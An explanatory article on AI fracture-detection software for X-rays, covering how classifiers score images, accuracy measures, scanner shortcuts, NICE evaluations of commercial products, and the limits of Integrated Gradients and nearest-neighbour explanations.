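# Integrated Gradients and nearest-neighbour explanations for fracture-detection models: what they can and cannot tell a user

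## How a fracture classifier works and what its user needs to know

A fracture classifier is a computer program that takes an X-ray and returns a score for how likely the image is to show a broken bone. Most are convolutional neural networks, models whose internal numbers engineers adjust to fit large collections of labelled images. Hospitals want them because the first person to interpret an X-ray in urgent care is often not a radiology specialist, and the specialist's report can arrive days or weeks later. Diagnosis is missed or delayed in around 3% to 10% of fracture cases, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

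The classifier gives a score but no reason for it, so two kinds of output meant to explain the score are commonly added. Integrated Gradients (IG) colours the pixels that raised or lowered the score, and nearest-neighbour explanations show past X-rays that the network treats as similar. Both use quantities inside the network, so it helps to follow one image through it first.

### From a wrist X-ray to a score

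A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and the fracture-detection software first standardises that grid. *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs* (2020) describes a system that Jones, Sharma and colleagues built for 16 regions of the adult skeleton. It crops away black borders and makes every image 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The first layer of the network then slides filters across the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Suppose one row of a filter holds the weights 1, −2 and 1. Over intact bone with brightness 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, the sum is 0. Over a thin dark line crossing the bone, with brightness 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, the sum is 1.0. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map,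 which has high values wherever the X-ray contains a thin dark line running in the direction the filter detects.

Training sets these weights automatically. It starts from an existing network or from random numbers, then repeatedly compares the network's scores with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. Jones and colleagues used a development set of 715,343 radiographs, annotated by 18 orthopaedic surgeons and 11 radiologists, and set aside a fifth of it for tuning and checking.

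Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so a deep map can respond to a combination of features, such as a dark line that meets a step in the bone's outer edge. Between layers, pooling shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. A last pooling step averages each of the deepest maps over the whole image, leaving one number per map. These numbers, typically several hundred to a couple of thousand, form the embedding, which is the only input to the final step. Some of them may vary with fracture lines, others with a plaster cast, the patient's age or the scanner's noise, and training does not force each number to track only one of these.

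The final step multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant. The result is the raw score, or logit. With an embedding cut down to three numbers (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.6, and a constant of −1.0:

logit = (1.2 × 2.0) − (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 1.0) − 1.0 = 1.6

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

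probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The score can be read as a probability only if somebody has compared the model's scores with real outcomes and found that they match, a property called calibration. If they do, about 83 in 100 images with a score of 0.83 contain a fracture. The German review *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Frakturerkennung* (2026) states that the program computes a statistical estimate from grey values and their positions, and does not recognise a fracture in any semantic sense.

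The system reports a fracture if the score reaches a set threshold, so the wrist counts as fractured at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. People choose the threshold according to which errors they are willing to tolerate. Jones and colleagues set a separate one for each body region so that the system would catch 92.5% of the fractures in their tuning images.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

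Sensitivity is the share of fractured images that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal images that it leaves unflagged. In a hypothetical set of nine wrist X-rays, the four with a fracture score 0.95, 0.83, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five normal ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Fractures flagged | Sensitivity | Normal images left unflagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
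| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches the last fracture but adds one more false alarm. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fracture image scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so it does not depend on the threshold. The fracture image scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs here, which gives an AUC of 17/20 = 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

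In *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*, Ramadanov, John and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product, BoneView, on a year of wrist X-rays from one German hospital. On front views, it flagged 196 fractures and missed 17, for a sensitivity of 92%. It raised 5 false alarms and gave 318 correct negatives, for a specificity of 98%. Those counts add up to 536 images, but the hospital had 556 front views, with 225 fractures among them. If BoneView had missed all 12 fractures absent from the counts, its sensitivity would fall to 87%. The study judged BoneView's results against the radiologist's report, but the software attached its result to a copy of every image, so the two may not have been fully independent.

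None of these measures gives the chance that a flagged image contains a fracture. That chance, the positive predictive value, depends on how common fractures are among the patients. Jones and colleagues report an AUC of 0.974, a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 81.3%, but only 47.4% of the flagged images contained a fracture, because only 15% of the test images did. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but fractures in 40% of images as in the German wrist series, about 77% of flagged images would contain a fracture.

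### Three questions that a score leaves open

A clinician looking at the 0.83 score for the wrist may want to know whether this prediction is right, whether the model relies on the fracture, or whether it will work on her own patients. People often treat these as one question about "trust", but the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

A hospital might have two X-ray machines that leave slightly different grain in their images. The machine beside the emergency department takes 500 wrist X-rays, 400 of them with a fracture. The machine in the outpatient clinic takes another 500, 50 of them with a fracture. A network that ignores the bone and flags every image with the emergency machine's grain would catch 400 of the 450 fractures and clear 450 of the 550 normal images. Its sensitivity would be 89%, its specificity 82% and its AUC 0.85, with ties counted as half.

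If a patient with a broken wrist is X-rayed on the emergency machine and the model flags the image, the prediction is correct, but it is based on the machine rather than the fracture. At a hospital where one machine takes every image, the model would give all patients the same score and its AUC would drop to 0.5. At a second hospital with the same two-machine arrangement, it would still perform well because the choice of machine would still be correlated with fractures.

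A network may respond to thin dark lines, as it should, and still be wrong about a particular wrist, because the channel of a small blood vessel can look like a crack. It may also do well on adults and badly on children, whose growth plates appear as dark bands across the bone.

The machine in this example is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image and the diagnosis. The grain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, lists possible hidden shortcuts in retrospective data, including scanner and site signatures, how annotators marked the images, and how often patients have implants. The review also cites a hip-fracture model for which much of the apparent performance came from patient and hospital variables.

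Testing a model at another hospital helps answer the last of the clinician's questions. *Artificial intelligence in spinal fracture imaging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for one type of spinal fracture whose AUC was 0.909 at the centre that trained it and 0.837 at an outside centre. A drop like that is a warning, but it does not identify the cause. The model may have used a shortcut that was missing at the second centre, or the second centre's patients may have had fractures that were harder to detect.

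### Two kinds of explanation

Integrated Gradients is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each pixel a share of the credit for the score. It starts from a baseline image, often all black, and gradually changes it into the patient's X-ray, adding up how much each pixel's change raises or lowers the score. These totals can be shown over the X-ray as a heatmap. The method is naturally suited to checking which parts of the image the model relies on. If the wrist's score of 0.83 comes from the grain in the background, the heatmap should show credit there.

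A nearest-neighbour explanation compares the embeddings of X-rays rather than their pixels. The software searches a library of X-rays with known diagnoses for those whose embeddings are closest to that of the wrist being examined, and displays them with their labels. If four of the five neighbours show fractured wrists, they appear to support a prediction of fracture. A radiologist can also check whether the retrieved images share the suspected break or only the same plaster cast. However, the network's own embeddings determine which images count as similar, so if they mainly reflect scanner noise, the software will retrieve images from the same scanner.

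Much of the medical literature uses a cruder heatmap, the class activation map (CAM). It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by its contribution to the fracture score, adds them up and enlarges the sum to fit the X-ray. The original version needs a network that ends in the averaging and weighting steps described above. Grad-CAM, the usual form, works with more networks because it gets the weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if the values in a map rose slightly. The heatmap is blurry because the last layer's grid is coarse. If that layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, far broader than a hairline crack.

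A heatmap can be judged separately on localisation and faithfulness. Localisation is how much the heatmap overlaps the region that experts mark as the lesion. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. For the network that responds only to grain, a heatmap that highlighted just the broken radius would score well on localisation but be entirely unfaithful. A faithful heatmap for that network would spread over the image and look like a malfunction. A user at the screen can judge only how plausible a heatmap looks, not how faithful it is.

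### What fracture software shows in the clinic

Commercial products mostly show neither Integrated Gradients nor nearest-neighbour explanations. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024) compiles the makers' own descriptions of their products, which NICE did not check independently. BoneView returns a copy of the X-ray with rectangles around suspected abnormalities, plus a summary sheet. RBfracture puts a red dot in its summary report when it has a finding, and draws a solid box for high confidence or a dashed box for low confidence. TechCare Alert also uses boxes and a summary image, and Rayvolve adds its results to the existing image series. None of these descriptions includes an attribution heatmap or a display of similar past cases. Some products in the wider market do use heatmaps, and *Systematic assessment of the medical utility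 of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) lists them with boxes and text indicators as the usual ways to highlight a region.

The confidence levels are also set by thresholds. In the BoneView version that Ramadanov and colleagues used, a score below 50% counts as negative, one between 50% and 90% counts as "doubtful" and is marked with a dotted box, and one above 90% counts as "positive" and is marked with a continuous line. The example wrist scored 0.83, so it would get a dotted box.

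Such a box is an output of the model, not an attribution. For the system of Jones and colleagues, annotators drew the smallest possible rectangle around each clinically relevant fracture. Some of the networks were trained to predict a pixel-by-pixel probability map of these locations as well as the overall fracture score. The finished software draws rectangles around the areas of the map that exceed a threshold. The designers chose to show rectangles instead of the map because physicians found them more useful. BoneView also produces boxes, but *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software*, a study of children's arm fractures, describes it as a two-stage object detector, in which one part of the network proposes candidate regions and another classifies them.

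A box is therefore a second prediction, of where the fracture is, and a doctor can check it against the bone. For a doctor working at night, that is arguably more useful than a heatmap. But the box doesn't show which pixels produced the prediction. Networks of this kind use pixels well outside the box, and noise from a scanner could push a doubtful finding over the threshold even when the box is exactly on the radius. Someone would have to run an attribution method on the detector's score to investigate that.

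### What official assessments say of the evidence

In January 2025 NICE allowed four products (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) into NHS urgent care for two years, on condition that their makers collect further evidence. It restricted a fifth, qMSK, to research because it found no study that compared clinicians with and without it. NICE (2025) has since moved the guidance to a new series as HTG739, without changing the recommendations.

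The committee considered 16 studies. In the key studies, readers' sensitivity rose when they had the software. It rose from 61% to 74% among emergency physicians with BoneView, from 74% to 83% with RBfracture, and from 79% to 94% with Rayvolve. Radiologists using TechCare Alert gained less, from 92% to 95%. No key study found a loss of specificity.

Those gains probably overstate the software's benefit somewhat. Clinical experts told the committee that the unaided readers did worse than the experts would expect in practice, which leaves more room for improvement. Most of the studies were retrospective, with readers judging images without seeing the patient or the case notes, and some included the software's own result in the reference standard. None took place in UK urgent care. The committee also warned that the training data might not represent local patients and that staff might come to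 rely too much on the tools. It suggested that clinicians interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI result.

The assessment covers the clinician's three questions unevenly. It deals at length with how often predictions are right on average. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* lists performance on particular groups of patients as supporting evidence, which ranks below essential evidence. NICE's list of research needs does not include which features of the image the products rely on.

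Better evidence on patients should come from a randomised trial of RBfracture, for which Novak and colleagues began recruiting in January 2026. Emergency departments and minor injury units in four NHS trusts switch the software on and off in alternate months for half a year. The main outcome is the share of patients with unnecessary healthcare contacts, such as an avoidable fracture-clinic visit or a return after a missed fracture. At least one author is affiliated with Radiobotics, which makes the software, and the radiologists and radiographers whose reports serve as the reference standard can see the AI output. The published protocol contains no results yet.

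## Integrated Gradients computed on an X-ray

Integrated Gradients (IG) fixes a flaw in a simpler heatmap, which colours each pixel by its gradient. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. Software can find every pixel's gradient in one backward pass through the network, much like the one used in training to adjust the weights, so a gradient heatmap takes little compute.

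### Where the plain gradient fails

A gradient describes only tiny changes to the X-ray, and tiny changes often make no difference to a confident prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, illustrated the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output here equals x from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A gradient heatmap would therefore show x as having no importance there, even though x is the only input and changing it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

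This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in fracture classifiers. For the wrist with a logit of 1.6 and a score of 0.83, raising the logit by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.014. For a wrist with a logit of 6 and a score of 0.998, the same increase raises the score by about 0.0002. Engineers can avoid this part of the problem by taking gradients of the logit instead of the score, but the ReLUs inside the network can still cause flattening. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) includes a plot of a photograph classifier's output as the picture fades in. The output for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes, so most of the large gradients occur while the picture is still faint.

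### The formula and its computation

IG collects gradients along the whole change from a baseline image to the X-ray. For pixel i:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is the baseline image and F is the model's score. As t goes from 0 to 1, the image blends from the baseline into the X-ray. With a black baseline and t = 0.25, every pixel has a quarter of its brightness in the X-ray. The integral is the pixel's average gradient over all these blends, and the formula multiplies it by the pixel's change in value from the baseline to the X-ray.

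In the single-input example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives IG = 1, the entire rise in the output.

A computer can't average over infinitely many blends, so it takes m evenly spaced ones:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

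With m = 5, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With m = 25, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so 300 steps take 300 passes whether the X-ray has ten thousand pixels or a million.

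Adding up the attributions shows whether m is large enough. Under a property called completeness, the exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the X-ray's score minus the baseline image's score. If a wrist X-ray scores 0.83 and a black baseline scores 0.03, the attributions should total 0.80. A total of 0.65 would mean that the software needs more steps.

The baseline image's score also affects how much of the X-ray's score the heatmap accounts for. If the classifier gave a black image 0.30, the heatmap would account for only 0.53 of the wrist's 0.83. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to pick a baseline image that scores near zero, and they report that black images do so in object recognition. An object recogniser with a thousand categories is unlikely to assign a black image to any one of them. A fracture classifier has only two possible answers and was probably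 never trained on a black image, so its developers need to check the score it gives one.

Displaying the attributions as a heatmap involves further choices. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* drops the plus and minus signs and caps the highest 1% of values so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest invisible. Without the signs, the heatmap doesn't show whether a pixel raised or lowered the fracture score. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs in their one medical example, a photograph of a retina, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red.

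### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues chose IG because it satisfies certain axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. They had tried to compare methods by experiment and found the results ambiguous. When a heatmap looks wrong, the network may be relying on the wrong pixels, or the heatmap may misrepresent a sound network. Altering the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in score doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because the network may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data.

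Besides completeness, they asked for these properties:

- Sensitivity: if the X-ray and the baseline image differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets some credit. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
- Dummy, a companion to sensitivity: a pixel that never affects the score gets no credit.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give identical scores for every possible image also have identical attributions, however engineers built them. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival methods, fail this one.
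- Linearity: if a system's score is a weighted sum of the scores of two networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a product that averages several networks, the heatmap of the average is the average of the heatmaps.

IG has all of these properties. The paper also claimed that IG was in one sense the only choice. IG follows a straight route from the baseline image to the X-ray, so every pixel completes the same fraction of its change at the same time. Other routes, such as brightening the left half of the image before the right, define other attribution methods, called path methods. The paper claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together, and that among methods using a single route, only IG treats interchangeable pixels equally.

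Later work found a gap in each step. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first gap to a theorem in economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. The theorem assumes that the total cost never falls when a participant demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't hold for a network, whose score can rise or fall as an input increases, and without them the axioms also allow routes that double back.

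Some routes can give a feature negative credit even though raising it can never lower the score. Suppose the score is F = a × b, and both features go from 0 to 1. The route raises a, raises b, lowers a, lowers b, raises a again, and finally raises b again. The score changes only when one feature moves while the other is at 1. Feature b gets a credit of 1 on its first rise, a gets −1 on its fall, and b gets another 1 on its last rise. The totals are −1 for a and 2 for b, which add up to 1, as completeness requires.

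Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get negative credit if the score never falls as the baseline image is changed into the X-ray, whatever the order of the changes. The methods that satisfy the enlarged list of axioms are averages over paths on which no feature moves back toward its baseline value. IG is one of them, but so is the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the features could be switched on one by one.

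The second step failed because the requirement about interchangeable pixels applies only when their values are equal. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a route can follow the straight line when the values are equal and bend otherwise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restored the result by adding affine scale invariance, under which the credits don't depend on the units of measurement. For example, storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 should not change a heatmap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that several other sets of axioms single out IG, but they thought it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

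These proofs should reassure a clinician only as far as the axioms match her question, and some of the axioms are matters of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features, with the features at 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. IG gives all the credit to the feature at 1, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The axioms also hold for every baseline image, so they don't help in choosing one.

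### A fracture line and a scanner artefact

The baseline image can determine whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut. Let F = a × b again, where a is now a fracture line and b is a scanner artefact, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model gives a high score only if both are present, and the patient's X-ray, at (1, 1), scores 1.

The baseline image has neither feature, so it is at (0, 0). On the straight path from there to (1, 1), both features equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is the value of b, which is t, so its average along the path is 0.5. The same holds for b, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

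If the baseline is instead an image that contains the artefact but no fracture, at (0, 1), the artefact stays at 1 throughout. The gradient for a is then always 1, so a gets a credit of 1. The artefact gets no credit, because the formula multiplies its average gradient by its change from the baseline, which is zero.

| Baseline image | Credit for the fracture line | Credit for the artefact |
|---|---|---|
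| Neither feature (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Artefact only (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Artefact at half strength (0, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fracture line only (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row, and removing the artefact would always lower its score from 1 to 0. All four baseline images score 0 and each pair of credits adds up to 1, so all four pairs pass the completeness check.

A hospital could easily end up in the situation in the second row by using a normal wrist X-ray from the same machine as the baseline. This seems sensible, since radiologists also compare a suspicious wrist with normal anatomy, but the machine's grain would be in both images. If the grain were identical, the heatmap would give all the credit to the bone, and a clinician might conclude that the model relies on the fracture alone.

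Even when the baseline image has neither feature, the credits don't measure how much the score would change if a feature were removed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If F = a² × b, where a is the fracture line and b is the artefact, the fracture line gets two thirds of the credit and the artefact one third, although removing either one brings the score down to 0.

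### Black baseline images and dark cracks

The factor (x_i − x′_i) causes a more specific problem on X-rays. With a black baseline, it equals the pixel's brightness, so a completely black pixel always gets zero credit, however important it is, and a dark grey one has its credit multiplied by a small number. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a blackbird as an object that such a heatmap would miss. Many fracture lines are dark because the X-ray beam passes more easily through the gap than through the bone on either side.

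The line-detecting filter from the previous section shows the effect. It has weights of 1, −2 and 1, and outputs 1.0 over a dark crack. Because the filter is a weighted sum, its gradient is constant, so each pixel's credit is its weight times the difference you get by subtracting its baseline value from its actual value. The table compares several baseline images for which the filter outputs 0.

| Baseline image | Bone, left (0.8) | Crack (0.3) | Bone, right (0.8) |
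|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| White (1) | −0.20 | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| Average of the black and white results | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Blurred copy (about 0.63) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Intact bone (0.8) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the crack negative credit. This is arithmetically correct, because a completely black crack would have produced an output of 1.6, and brightening it to 0.3 lowered the output to 1.0. But it is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether the filter responds to cracks. The heatmap would show two bright edges with a hole where the fracture is.

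Sundararajan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their retina example, which used a black baseline image. The inside of the lesions had negative credit and the rim had positive credit, and they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. It may well do so, but the heatmap alone can't establish this, because a filter with its largest weight on the dark centre yields the same pattern from a black baseline.

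The original argument for a black baseline was that black stands for absence, which is plausible in a photograph of an object. On an X-ray, though, black is a measurement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes a similar point about blood sugar in a model that predicts a patient's risk. Zero looks like a neutral baseline, but a patient with a blood sugar of zero would be dead, and IG from zero would still assign that reading no attribution.

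Published descriptions sometimes leave the baseline's colour unclear. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes an IG experiment with an "all-zero" baseline image. Such an image is black if the software stores brightness from 0 to 1, but mid-grey if the software first shifts the values so that they average zero. Anyone comparing two IG heatmaps of the same fracture should check the baseline's colour before attributing any difference to the models.

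### Blurred and averaged baseline images

Using a blurred copy of the patient's own X-ray as the baseline avoids most of the trouble with dark pixels. The blur fills the crack with the brightness of the surrounding bone, so the crack differs from the baseline and can receive credit. In the table above, the crack receives two thirds of the total credit with this baseline. The comparison is also easy to interpret, because it measures what the fine detail added to the score.

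*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that a blurred baseline image favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. This can highlight hairline cracks, but also scanner grain. Broad features survive the blur, so they get less credit. If a model has learned that darker overall exposures come from the emergency department, the heatmap would largely miss this shortcut because the blurred copy has the same exposure. The same thing happens when a baseline image already contains the artefact.

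Several other candidate baselines give every pixel a nonzero multiplier but do not represent missing information. One is the image that differs as much as possible from the X-ray at every pixel, within the permitted brightness range, which makes it a kind of negative of the patient's X-ray. Random noise represents missing information better, but some noisy pixels will happen to match the X-ray, and those pixels will receive zero attribution regardless of how much they matter to the model.

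Averaging the results over many baseline images smooths out such accidents. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws the baseline images from the training set, so each is at least a real X-ray. A pixel's credit then reflects how this patient differs from other patients. In the artefact example, suppose the baseline images show no fractures and half of them contain the artefact. The average credits are 0.75 for the fracture line and 0.25 for the artefact. If nine in ten contain the artefact, its credit falls to 0.05. A shortcut that is common in the training set therefore tends to look faint in the heatmap, even if the model depends on it just as much.

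*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients, which averages over baseline images, often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This seems likely on wrist X-rays when patients' hands lie in different positions, because a patch that is background in one image can be bone in another.

Yuan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification*, used averaging differently. They studied models that detect pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and ran IG from a single image made by fusing all the training X-rays. This needs only one route per patient, but the fused image is blurry and resembles no real patient's chest. They then erased all credit outside a template of the places where pneumothorax occurs. The resulting heatmaps overlapped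 better with radiologists' markings, by 97.8% on one measure averaged over three explanation methods. However, the template changes the heatmap without changing the model, so if the model relied on a shortcut outside the lungs, the template would erase the credit for that too.

A blurred copy of the X-ray or an estimate of the intact bone is usually a better baseline than a black image when the feature of interest is a dark fracture line. Checking for a suspected shortcut requires a baseline that lacks the shortcut. One baseline is unlikely to suit both purposes, and readers can't tell which comparison a heatmap shows unless it comes with a description of its baseline.

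### SmoothGrad and Guided IG

IG heatmaps often look speckled, with credit scattered far from anything a doctor would consider relevant. Researchers generally blame sharp fluctuations in the gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs, a very small change to the image can cause a disproportionately large change in its attributions. Two nearly identical X-rays of the same wrist could therefore produce noticeably different heatmaps.

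SmoothGrad makes many copies of the X-ray, adds different random noise to each and averages their heatmaps, which can come from plain gradients or IG. Averaging tends to cancel speckles that depend on the exact pixel values and keep credit that appears in most copies. The noise may hide a fine crack, so whoever sets its strength needs to check that the fracture is still visible in the copies.

Ordinary IG brightens all the pixels in step, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a route that reveals the least important pixels first, with importance measured by the network's gradients along the way. In the paper's example, a photograph of a flower pot, the Guided IG map has less noise outside the pot. Another variant, by Xu and colleagues, starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

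A cleaner heatmap is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the network. If a network relies on scanner grain, a method that removes speckles could remove the evidence of that reliance. Randomising the network's weights or comparing heatmaps with marked lesions tests the methods more directly than judging how clean the heatmaps look.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

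The variants so far differ in their baseline image, averaging or route. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues identified a limit that tuning these choices more carefully can't remove.

Suppose a user wants to know how the model's score would respond if one feature of this X-ray changed by a limited amount, for example whether the score would change at all if the pixels of a watermark changed. She sees only the attributions and has to choose between two possible answers. Her sensitivity is the share of cases in which she recognises a model that does respond, and her specificity is the share in which she recognises one that doesn't. Both are guarantees, so they refer to the worst case among all the models she might be facing.

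The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, which covers IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP. It makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline image lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, with any behaviour near this X-ray that the user wants to test for. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify. Purely linear models don't, and for those IG recovers the model's behaviour exactly.

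Under these conditions, specificity can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity. A user guaranteed to catch 80% of the models that respond to the watermark can't be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of those that ignore it. She could get the same result without the heatmap by picking 80% of all models at random and saying that they respond.

The idea of the proof fits into one pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.8, the baseline image is black, and the user wants to know what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. With a single feature, completeness fixes the credit at the score for 0.8 minus the score for 0. In each of these hypothetical models, straight lines join the points:

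| Model near 0.8 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The pixel gets the same credit in three models that react differently when it changes, and different credits in two that react identically. By linearity, the argument extends to whole images. When a model's score is a sum of one term per pixel, each pixel's credit depends only on its own term, so the other pixels can't be used to tell the models apart. The general proof takes any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish and any value of the credit, and constructs a model with each behaviour in which the pixel gets that credit.

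Positive credit on a pixel therefore doesn't guarantee that brightening it would raise the score, and zero credit doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it, though heatmaps are commonly read in both ways. The artefact example illustrated the zero-credit case with one baseline image, but the theorem covers any baseline that meets its first condition, as well as averages over many such baselines. It also covers Guided IG in its pure form, because when the score is a sum of separate terms, every route between the same two images gives the same credits.

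The theorem establishes that misleading models exist within a large family, but not how often training produces them. Two results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that misleading attributions are not rare. In one very simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

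The image results apply less directly to X-rays. The images were handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs, and each question concerned a single pixel. A single pixel rarely matters much to a fracture classifier, and a radiologist would ask about a region. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how badly IG does on a whole fracture line. On these image tasks, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around one image, did no better than IG, though they sometimes did much better on tabular data.

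A defender of IG could also argue that it was designed to divide the difference between two scores among the pixels, which it does exactly, and not to answer the question in the theorem. I think this argument justifies the mathematics but not the way people use the heatmaps.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that retina specialists might use IG to build trust in a network and to decide borderline grades. Both uses rely on the assumption that the attribution IG gives a lesion indicates how the network's output would change if the lesion were different.

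*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a separate limit on ranking features that tend to occur together. It assumes that several models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. At the hospital with two machines, one training run might produce a network that relies mainly on the grain, and another might produce one that relies mainly on the fracture line. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change its order between them, so it isn't stable. A fixed order is wrong about one of the networks, and leaving the two features unordered makes the ranking incomplete. This matters more to a hospital whose supplier retrains the product every year than to one with a single fixed network.

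### Testing a stated question by changing the image

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from attributions, but not what she can learn by running the model again. To test whether the score depends on the artefact, she can remove the artefact and compare the two scores. In the F = a × b example, the score drops from 1 to 0, and the comparison doesn't require a baseline image.

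A broader question takes more runs. Suppose the user asks whether any change to a pixel of up to δ moves the score by at least ε. The test tries n random values within that range and reports a dependence if any of them moves the score by more than a set amount. It never raises a false alarm about a pixel that the model ignores. Its chance of catching a real dependence is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

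Here L is the steepest rate at which the score can change. For a brightness range of 0.05, a change in score of 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If the score can change ten times as steeply, the response may be confined to a much narrower band of brightness, and it takes 57 runs to pass 90%. The number of runs needed also grows very fast with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

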